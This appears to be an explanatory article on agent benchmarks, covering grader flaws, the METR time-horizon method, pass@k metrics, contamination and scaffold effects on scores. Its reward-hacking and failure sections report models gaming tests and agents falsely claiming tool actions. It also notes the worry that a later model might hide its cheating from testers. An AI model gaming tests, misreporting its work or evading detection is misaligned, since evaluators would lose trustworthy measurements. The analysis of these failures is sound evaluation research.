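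The checklist has been most useful on CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications, where Zhu and colleagues report that it reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points. Most of that reduction seems to come from fixing one grader, whose flaw alone inflated results by 32.5%. The grader was meant to detect time-based attacks, in which the attacker tells the database to pause if a guess about its contents is true, then checks for a delay. It only checked whether the pause command, `SLEEP`, appeared in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it.

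The second fix concerned attacks that trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. In trial runs, agents succeeded suspiciously often. They could contact the server directly, without tricking the application. After the developers blocked that route, success rates fell by 10%.

### What happened to SWE-bench

Zhu and colleagues also report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. The figure comes from Yu and colleagues, who found that 11 entries, or 24.4%, changed rank, which implies a total of 45 entries rather than 50. In his slides, Zhu attributes the changes to additional tests, but they also depended on a second correction.

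Yu and colleagues looked for weak tests by having GPT-4o write additional tests. They ran these on the original programmers' fix and the agents' patches, and two researchers reviewed every case where the results differed. They found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for those tasks, and 92 of these patches were wrong.

The second correction fixed the program that reads the test log. The program sometimes mistook a line of commentary for a test name, which left errors in the benchmark's lists of tests for 271 tasks. With both corrections, Yu and colleagues identified 169 patches that had wrongly passed, an average of fewer than four tasks, or about 0.8 percentage points, for each of the 45 entries. The ranks changed because many entries had similar scores, so the correction affects the ranking far more than it affects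 estimates of how capable these agents are.

In February 2026, OpenAI looked for the opposite mistake, correct solutions that fail, by auditing 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests enforced unstated implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions the description didn't ask for.

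The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the problems that were hardest for models, and unfair tests can make a problem hard. That share is 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. A system that couldn't guess the hidden requirements would struggle to score above about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, partly for this reason and partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training.

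It later withdrew that recommendation too. Its estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken comes from two reviews of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a review with five engineers per task found 249. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little, which was the most common problem chosen by the engineers in 9.4% of tasks and by the agents in 4.1%.

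Models can pass some of the broken tasks. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. Some of those passes may come from tests that check too little, and others from good guesses or knowledge of the original fix. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write for testing models, because open-source projects write their tests to check one particular change, not every possible solution.

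τ-bench scores from before and after the corrections to its airline and retail tasks are not comparable, even though they carry the same benchmark name.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut that the tester didn't intend. SWE-Lancer, which is based on freelance programming jobs, allowed such a shortcut. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but the agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password. It could then score 100% by replacing every test with one that checks whether 1 equals 1. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a possibility, but other testers have caught models taking similar shortcuts on their own.

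METR is a research organisation that tests how well AI systems handle long tasks. Its main measure is the time horizon, which UK AISI also estimates for cyber tasks. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours are the expert's time, not the agent's, and agents are often several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

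METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it arrives at the number. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a logistic curve to the results. With time on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

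where $t$ is the human working time, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 6 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the predicted success rate is 80% on a task of an hour and a half, 50% at 6 hours and 20% at 24 hours.

Because the curve depends heavily on the longest tasks, and a suite has few of them, a handful of undeserved passes can change the estimate a lot. METR searches for undeserved passes by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people review each suspicious run. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's first results corresponded to a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking.

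GPT-5.6 Sol was a harder case. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
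|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

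Counting cheating as failure is the easiest of the three options to defend for a standard score, because the agent didn't do the task as set. But it probably understates what the model can do. A model that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without it, and in Cursor's audit, Opus 4.8 could evidently solve on its own most of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. The best solution is to close the shortcut and run the task again, though this takes more work and the model may find another shortcut.

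Detection also depends on the model cheating fairly openly. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that testers would notice worse tendencies too. METR would worry more about a later model that appeared to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### One success in k tries, or k in a row

Even a perfect grader only decides whether a single run succeeded. Repeated runs of the same system can differ a great deal, as Wiedmann and colleagues found, so testers need a way to combine the results. The two common measures have confusingly similar names. For $k$ independent tries with success probability $p$, they are

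$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. El Filali and Bedar use the example of an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. For three tries:

$$\text{pass@}3 = 1 - 0.3^3 = 97.3\% \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^3 = 0.7^3 = 34.3\%$$

Pass@k measures whether the system can find a solution in several tries, which suits a programmer who can test three suggested patches and keep one that passes. Pass^k measures whether the system succeeds on every try, which matters more to an airline because the system has to work for each customer.

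In practice, testers don't know $p$. They run each task $n$ times and count $c$ successes. Putting $c/n$ into the formula for pass^k gives an estimate that is too high on average. Yao and colleagues instead calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 7 successes in 10 runs, 35 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate is 29.2%, rather than the 34.3% given by cubing the 70% success rate. The equivalent estimate of pass@k is the share of groups with at least one success, which here is 119 out of 120, or 99.2%.

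Testers have to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average over tasks. An average success rate of 70% could mean that an agent succeeds 70% of the time on every task, or that it always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. In the second case, pass@3 and pass^3 are both 70%. Real systems are somewhere in between. Yao and colleagues' GPT-4o agent succeeded on about 61% of retail attempts, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally difficult for it, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others.

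Both measures also magnify grading errors. Suppose a grader has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each failed attempt, independent of the others. A system that never solves the task then has a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten tries. If the grader instead has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each successful attempt, a system that always solves the task has a pass^10 of 60%.

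## What agentic tests measure that question-answer tests do not

An agentic evaluation is slow and expensive, so it is worth running only if it measures something a cheaper test misses. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost per item of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 23 benchmarks. It puts an MMLU question at $0.006 and a SWE-bench Verified task at $1.19, about 200 times as much. The cost row below uses these estimates.

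| Property | Question-answer benchmark | Agentic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The whole question, given at the start | An instruction and a starting state; the system finds out the rest by acting |
| Steps | Usually one model call | A handful to hundreds, each depending on earlier ones |
| What testers grade | An answer, against a reference | The end state, sometimes the trajectory |
| Randomness | The sampling of tokens | Also the environment, simulated users and hardware |
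| Model fees per item | $0.004 to $0.12, mostly around a cent | $0.38 to $1.89 |
| Contamination | Answers in the training data | Also answers that the system finds during the run |
| What the score supports | The model can answer questions of this kind | This system, with this scaffold and budget, can complete tasks of this kind |

### Do the two kinds of test rank models alike?

If a single ability determined both kinds of score, an agentic benchmark would add little to an MMLU ranking. Researchers check this with correlations such as Spearman's, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

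*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between scores on MMLU and SWE-bench Verified. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their SWE-bench scores differed by up to 30 points. A mathematics test and a test of short programs were also poor predictors of SWE-bench scores.

This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The MMLU scores came from base models, while the SWE-bench scores came from versions that had been through further training, which developers often use to improve agent skills. The MMLU scores are also very close together, which tends to weaken their correlation with other scores.

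Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, by contrast, reports a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was almost as high for pairs from different categories (0.68) as for pairs from the same one (0.79). But the categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so these figures don't directly compare knowledge tests with agentic ones. Some pairs may have only five models in common. Epoch also warns that a wide range of release dates raises correlations. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

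Factor analysis examines many benchmarks at once and asks how much of the variation in scores a few hidden abilities, called factors, could explain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with that factor. Terminal-Bench had a loading of 0.834 and τ-bench 0.818, about the same as MMLU-Pro's 0.825. If there is only one factor, the expected correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, which for Terminal-Bench and MMLU-Pro is

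$$r \approx 0.834 \times 0.825 \approx 0.69$$

The factor explains 70% of the variance in Terminal-Bench scores and 67% in τ-bench scores, but only 59% in Humanity's Last Exam scores, based on the squared loadings. In these data, the agentic tests are therefore less distinctive than the exam. This strongly supports the view that one general capability explains most differences between models. However, only two of the ten benchmarks are clearly agentic, which is too few to reliably reveal a separate agentic factor.

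Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a hint of one in a broader collection. It used a related method, principal component analysis, and found a main component that explained about half of the variance. A second component was only borderline significant. Its largest positive weights were on a simulated company, two tests of computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, while video questions and very hard mathematics had negative weights. The title refers to Claude because the five models that scored highest on this second component were all Claude models.

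Epoch describes two possible reasons why the main component dominates. One is that a single ability underlies all the tasks, so improving it improves everything (a "deep" world). The other is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all (a "contingent" world). Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the world is contingent, knowledge scores predict agentic ability only as long as developers keep training for both.

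*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, makes a stronger case for a distinct agentic component. It fits four abilities instead of one and includes human groups from average people to committees of experts. The best models very probably exceed every human group on the scientific knowledge and reasoning axis, but on the agentic capability axis they had only about reached the level of a skilled generalist by late August 2026. The four-axis version also predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did.

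The evidence for it is thin, though. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have scores, and repeated fits produced different axes without extra assumptions. The human groups may also account for part of the separation, and a difference between people and models doesn't show that models differ from each other in the same way. The *ADELE technical blog* also contrasts an earlier study that found three factors in language models with another that found one.

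In a more practical test, Song and colleagues tried to predict a new model's agentic scores from questions that are cheap to run. They used 14 recent models, four agentic benchmarks and a single scaffold. For each agentic benchmark, they selected 100 items from 19 non-agentic benchmarks, used 13 of the models to fit the relationship between scores on those items and the agentic score, and then predicted the fourteenth model's score. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. Their mean Spearman correlation with the actual scores was 0.81, though it was lower on SWE-bench Verified, at 0.67. Given two models, the method picked the better agent 84% of the time.

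A question can help predict a model's score on an agentic test without testing the same ability. SWE-bench Verified involves only text, but 65 of the 100 questions selected to predict its scores test visual understanding. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models already handle the coding questions, so visual puzzles now do more to separate strong models from weaker ones. A developer who trained a model on visual puzzles would have little reason to expect it to fix more bugs.

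The most plausible reading is that a general capability explains most of the variation across a wide range of models, and that agentic differences matter when models are otherwise close. If so, question-answer scores are a fair guide to whether this year's model will be a better agent than one from three years ago, but they don't reliably show which of two current leaders will be better. There may also be no single agentic ability. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 among six agentic benchmarks.

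### What acting adds to knowledge

An agent that knew no Python could not repair `price.py`, however well it used the terminal. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) separates abilities that testers can measure outside an environment, such as reasoning and using knowledge, from how a model uses them while it interacts with one. During interaction, the model must also choose actions before it knows their results, recover from errors, and keep track of the task over many steps.

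Small differences in reliability per step can become large differences in task success. If a task needs $n$ steps and each succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability $q^n$. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) reports that AgencyBench, a collection of long tasks, averages 90 tool calls per task. Over 90 steps, an agent that gets 99% of steps right would succeed 40% of the time, and one that gets 98% right would succeed 16% of the time. A one-point difference per step, which would be hard to detect with a question-answer test, becomes a 24-point difference in task success.

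Recovery changes the calculation. If an agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, its effective success rate per step is

$$q' = 1 - (1-q)(1-r)$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability $q = 0.98$ and repairs a mistake with probability $r = 0.5$, its effective success rate per step is $q + (1-q)r = 0.99$. That matches an agent that makes half as many mistakes but repairs none. Real steps are neither independent nor equally important, but the example suggests how models with nearly equal knowledge scores could differ by 30 points on agentic tests. A question-answer test can't fully measure $r$, because a reasoning model can check its work before it answers, but the test doesn't show it what a wrong step would have caused.

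More reasoning doesn't necessarily produce better actions. Patel and colleagues describe an experiment with 40 industrial maintenance scenarios in which the clarity score rose from 61% to 92% after researchers switched on extended reasoning for a planning model, but data retrieval did not improve. A single answer also can't show whether a model learns during a task. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence of such learning so far on EBR-bench, which is meant to detect learning from experience.

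### Why a failed run is harder to explain

If a model has the airline's policy in its prompt and wrongly answers that an agent may change a basic economy flight, it has probably misread or misapplied the policy. The agent in run B of the flight example made the same mistake by actually changing the flight, and its mistake has more possible explanations. It may have misunderstood the rule, lost track of it during the conversation, or overlooked the cabin when it read the reservation, and the final database would be the same in each case.

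The result of a task also depends on how the required abilities combine. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) distinguishes compensatory tasks, in which a strength can make up for a weakness, from bottlenecked tasks, in which the weakest required ability limits the result. In a bottlenecked task, a developer can correct one weakness and see no change in the score because another weakness still causes the failure.

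Some failures don't appear in the final answer. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports agents that claimed to have logged or updated information without calling the tool that would have done it. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai and tested the agents with software of the same name, but the agents' claims are easy to check against the trajectory.

Testing the parts separately can narrow down the cause. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) does this for mathematics without giving the model any tools. In some of its tasks, the model sees a partly completed solution and judges whether it is correct, finds the first error or suggests a repair. Qin and colleagues turned trajectories into questions, for instance by showing the first steps of a successful run and asking for the next one. Scores on these questions correlated much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified scores than MMLU scores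 did.

A question-answer test can therefore measure part of agentic ability if its questions come from agents' work. But each question from Qin and colleagues supplies the history of the work so far, so the model never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier mistakes.

### Contamination before and during the run

Both kinds of test can be contaminated by answers in the training data. If a share $c$ of the items is contaminated, and the system passes all of those but would otherwise have passed each with probability $p$, its score rises by

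$$c(1-p)$$

If a fifth of the items are contaminated and the true success rate is 60%, the score is 8 points too high. The inflation is smaller for strong systems because they would have passed many of the contaminated items anyway.

Contamination from training is hard to detect because a model that remembers an answer may produce the same output as one that works it out. Evaluators usually protect against it by writing new items or keeping items private. Qin and colleagues took code repositories from recent conferences to reduce the risk. Epoch points out a deeper problem. Outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unfamiliar to it. Developers also buy or build practice environments for many kinds of work. Training on tasks similar to those in a test weakens any conclusion about tasks that nobody prepared the model for, even though it isn't strictly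 contamination.

A system with web access can also find the answer during the run, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro. This form of contamination leaves evidence, because the trajectory records which pages and files the system opened. Testers can prevent it by blocking the network, but the test then resembles ordinary work less closely, since a sensible programmer would look for an existing fix before writing a new one. Whether retrieval counts as cheating depends on whether the score is meant to measure the ability to write a fix or the ability to get a bug fixed. New tasks protect against both forms of contamination only until somebody publishes the solutions.

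### Cost and saturation

Ndzomga puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at roughly $800 in model fees, though his cost table lists only seven of them, with medians that add up to $790. A SWE-bench Verified task cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and the scaffold, and the most expensive run of GAIA cost $2,829. The whole leaderboard cost about $40,000, even though each combination of model and scaffold was run only once.

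Measuring a score precisely costs far more on SWE-bench Verified, an agentic test, than on MMLU, a question-answer test. At a score of 50%, a standard error of 2 percentage points requires 625 items. At Song and colleagues' prices, that many items would cost about $4 on MMLU and $744 on SWE-bench Verified.

Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on tasks that earlier agents solved in 30% to 70% of attempts, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails do little to rank them. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings. Small subsets predicted the scores themselves less reliably, so a tester who needs to know how often a system succeeds still has to run the full set.

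Researchers call a benchmark saturated once it can no longer rank the strongest models, as happened with MMLU. The four-axis analysis has a separate "Legacy QA" axis made up mainly of older question-answer tests. The eight tests that define it most clearly were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which already scored around 90%. The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids saturation by combining many benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare models that are years apart.

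Agentic benchmarks saturate too, but their designers can counter this by making the tasks longer. Epoch's MirrorCode gives a system weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026. Longer tasks make the benchmarks more expensive to run, however.

### Why keep question-answer tests?

Low cost matters most during development, when a team may want to compare dozens of versions of a model. Base models can't follow instructions well enough to complete an agentic task, so question-answer tests may be the only option at that stage. Later, the team can use a cheap set of questions to choose which versions to put through a full agentic evaluation. Song and colleagues recommend this use, but warn that predictions may get worse for a new model that differs greatly from those used to fit the prediction method.

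Question-answer scores are also easier to attribute to the model. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that benchmark designers must state whether they are comparing complete systems or models under a common set-up. When a test uses one model call and no tools, the score depends mostly on the model, although the prompt still matters. If an agent gives customers wrong information about refunds, asking it a few direct questions can show whether it knows the policy.

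### Agentic tests are artificial too

Agentic tests simplify real work with features such as a simulated customer, a frozen clock and a database that resets after every run, so a high score may not carry over to real work, or even to a hidden part of the same test. Patel and colleagues report on a competition with 149 teams that had public and hidden evaluations. On the planning track, which had 20 ranked entries, the Spearman correlation between the public and hidden rankings was 0.69. The rankings carried over to some extent, but hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower than public ones. On the execution track, which had 13 ranked entries, the correlation was −0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to +0.45, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

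*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compares gains on seven coding-agent benchmarks with changes in ratings from people who worked with the agents. The correlation was 0.66 for the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 and −0.11 for the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5. These results don't show that a better score means a more useful assistant, and with only seven benchmarks, even the 0.66 could be chance.

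In an open-world evaluation, testers give a system a long job in the real world, such as running a small online shop for a month, and study a few runs closely. The system has to deal with real customers, changing websites and problems that no designer planned for. There is no prepared answer to remember or look up, and people can judge the result without a grader written in advance.

Open-world evaluations give testers less control. Testers can't restore the starting state, so two systems never get quite the same test, and a handful of runs can't give a precise success rate. These evaluations are therefore better for finding out whether a system can do something at all, and which obstacles stop it, than for ranking systems or estimating how often they succeed. Mistakes may also affect people who never agreed to take part.

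## How much of a score belongs to the model

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores, which come from the same unpublished set of games.

A score on this benchmark compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed, so a system that finishes a game in more actions than people needed gets less than full marks. Before the benchmark's release, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median player among those who completed each level as its human baseline.

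The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model gets all the information it needs to solve the game, but it can keep a thought for later only by writing it in its visible notes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, this harness preserves the model's private reasoning between calls and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

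ARC Prize ran both scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
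| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |

The two headline scores were each the best in their column, but they came from different effort settings. The scaffold changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 at high effort. It also made the maximum-effort run about a third cheaper. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

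ARC Prize scores only one run per setting, so the drop from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% with a little could be partly noise, and the small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean very little. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the columns, which was at least 35 points at every setting.

### Which of the two scores counts?

OpenAI had already run into this problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that ARC Prize's official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction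 instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI argues that the higher number reflects how customers use the model, because ChatGPT and Codex both retain reasoning and compact long conversations. A test without those features underestimates the performance customers get.

ARC Prize defends the lower score by arguing that a shared interface allows comparison across developers. It also believes that an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently, should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels the scaffold. It says the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer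 designed for it.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objects to scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He does not object to general settings that every customer can use. He concedes that letting developers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this if testers report the settings and the cost.

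A test with Duke University shows why he rejects purpose-built scaffolds. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted scaffold, scored 97.1% on a game environment that the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score mostly measured the builders' understanding of the game. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves is different, because it gives the model no information about the games.

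The human baseline is another argument for OpenAI's position. ARC Prize's testing policy is meant to put people and machines through the same procedure, so that neither benefits from extra context. But people remember what they were thinking one move ago without writing it down. If the aim is to compare a model with a human player, letting the model keep its reasoning between moves makes the conditions more alike.

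The case for the Standard harness is stronger when the aim is to compare models with each other, but a common interface is fair only if it handicaps each model by the same amount. The Decoder describes a dispute about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's. If so, some of Claude Opus 5's lead over Sol in the official scores came from the scaffold. OpenAI claims to have overtaken Opus 5, by 38.3% to 30.2%, but the two scores come from different scaffolds and different sets of games, one public and the other the unpublished set used for ARC Prize's leaderboard.

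The most widely shared comparison in September set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage used it. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from a different one, so the 92-point gap combines a change of model with a change of harness. One way to separate the two effects is to change the model first. Within the Standard harness, going from Sol to Astra adds 55 points, and changing the harness then adds 37.

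The split depends on whether the scaffold or the model is changed first. The two settings gave Sol 25 points on the public games. If they would have given it the same 25 on the unpublished ones, changing the scaffold first would account for 25 points, and changing the model for 67. Both calculations are correct, but they differ by 12 points. Those 12 points are an interaction, an effect of one particular combination of model and scaffold that neither has alone. A single score therefore can't be divided neatly into the model's share and the scaffold's, but scores for many models in many scaffolds can be used to estimate how large such interactions usually are.

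### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, set out to collect such scores. They argue that scaffolds greatly affect accuracy and cost, but that testers rarely compare them. They chose nine benchmarks and nine models, and found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of those models in the same scaffold.

Their evaluation framework keeps the scaffold separate from the benchmark. A developer can add a scaffold by writing one small Python function that takes a task and returns a response. The framework runs tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines and records every model call and its cost. The first version of the leaderboard covered 21,730 runs in web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service.

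On several benchmarks, the researchers could compare a scaffold designed for that kind of task with a general one. The specialised scaffold was SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset, and CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce the results of published papers from their code. The general scaffold, Generalist, ran on both benchmarks and on τ-bench's airline tasks. Online-Mind2Web had two web scaffolds, one that automates a browser and one that works from screenshots.

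Getting these combinations to work was difficult. Many scaffolds contained code for specific models, and some failed without an error message, which made the model look weaker. When OpenAI removed one setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini, several scaffolds stopped working with those two models. A tester who missed the cause would have attributed the low scores to the models.

Scaffolds can also make a model look better than it is. One designed for τ-bench, which put worked examples in the prompt, leaked data from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found the leak in the logs after spending a considerable sum on the runs, and excluded that scaffold from their analysis.

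The effect of an instruction can also depend on the model. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 followed this instruction so strictly that it sometimes declined to answer after finding the right information, while other models were less affected. The resulting difference in accuracy partly reflects how each model interprets the instruction.

Even the model may change between tests. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name. Some services that resell access to many models may also supply versions of the same model with different numerical precision under one name.

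Recording the cost changes which result looks best. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the price. With 102 tasks, a 3-point gap is about half the standard error of the difference, if the two scores are treated as independent, so the cheaper model may be just as good. In most of the comparisons, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy, even though it costs more.

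### Splitting the variation

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses the leaderboard's data to estimate how far its rankings can be trusted. By then the leaderboard had grown to 29,923 runs with 13 scaffolds and 54 models. The paper counts the same model at different reasoning efforts as separate models, so GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort are two of the 54. Another collection, the Harbor Index, brought the total to 30,859 runs.

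Hardy and colleagues use generalizability theory, a method from psychological and educational testing. An essay's mark depends on the student, the topic and the marker. A school that wants to rank its students has to know how much of the variation in marks comes from the students. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, the models are the students, the tasks are the topics and the scaffolds are the markers.

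They describe the probability $p$ that a run succeeds by its log-odds, which are 0 at a probability of 50% and rise without limit as the probability approaches 100%. In slightly simplified notation, with $M$ for model, $C$ for scaffold and $T$ for task, the equation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + u_M + u_C + u_T + u_{MC} + u_{MT} + u_{CT}$$

The constant $\beta_0$ sets the overall level, and every other term raises or lowers the chance of success:

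| Term | What a high value means |
|---|---|
| $u_M$ | The model does well in every scaffold and on every task |
| $u_C$ | The scaffold helps every model |
| $u_T$ | The task is easy for every system |
| $u_{MC}$ | This model does unusually well in this scaffold |
| $u_{MT}$ | This model is unusually good at this task |
| $u_{CT}$ | This scaffold suits this task, for instance because it has the right tool |

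Each kind of term has a variance $\sigma^2$, which measures how much the term varies from case to case. If $\sigma_M^2$ is large, the models differ a lot in general ability. If $\sigma_{MC}^2$ is large, the best model in one scaffold may be mediocre in another. A residual variance $\sigma_e^2$ covers chance and any effect specific to one combination of model, scaffold and task. The data contain too few repeated runs to separate the two, and the method fixes the residual at $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29.

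A benchmark ranks models reliably if the differences between models are large compared with everything else that can change their order. With $n_T$ tasks and $n_C$ scaffolds, the formula for the reliability of a model ranking is

$$E\rho_M^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MC}^2}{n_C} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T\, n_C}}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the average scores they would get across all tasks and scaffolds of that kind.

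Suppose the variance is 1 for models, 0.5 for model–scaffold combinations and 1 for model–task combinations. These numbers are invented. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{50} + \frac{0.5}{1} + \frac{3.29}{50}} = \frac{1}{1.586} \approx 0.63$$

With unlimited tasks, the second and fourth terms of the denominator disappear, but the 0.5 stays, and the reliability rises only to $1/1.5 \approx 0.67$. With 50 tasks and three scaffolds, it is

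$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{50} + \frac{0.5}{3} + \frac{3.29}{150}} = \frac{1}{1.209} \approx 0.83$$

Testing in three scaffolds takes 150 runs per model. If the tester had used those runs on 150 different tasks in one scaffold, the reliability would have been 0.65.

The same numbers give the risk of ranking two models in the wrong order. If one model's log-odds are truly 1 higher than the other's, a randomly chosen scaffold reverses their order about 16% of the time, even with unlimited tasks. Averaging over three scaffolds reduces the risk to about 4%.

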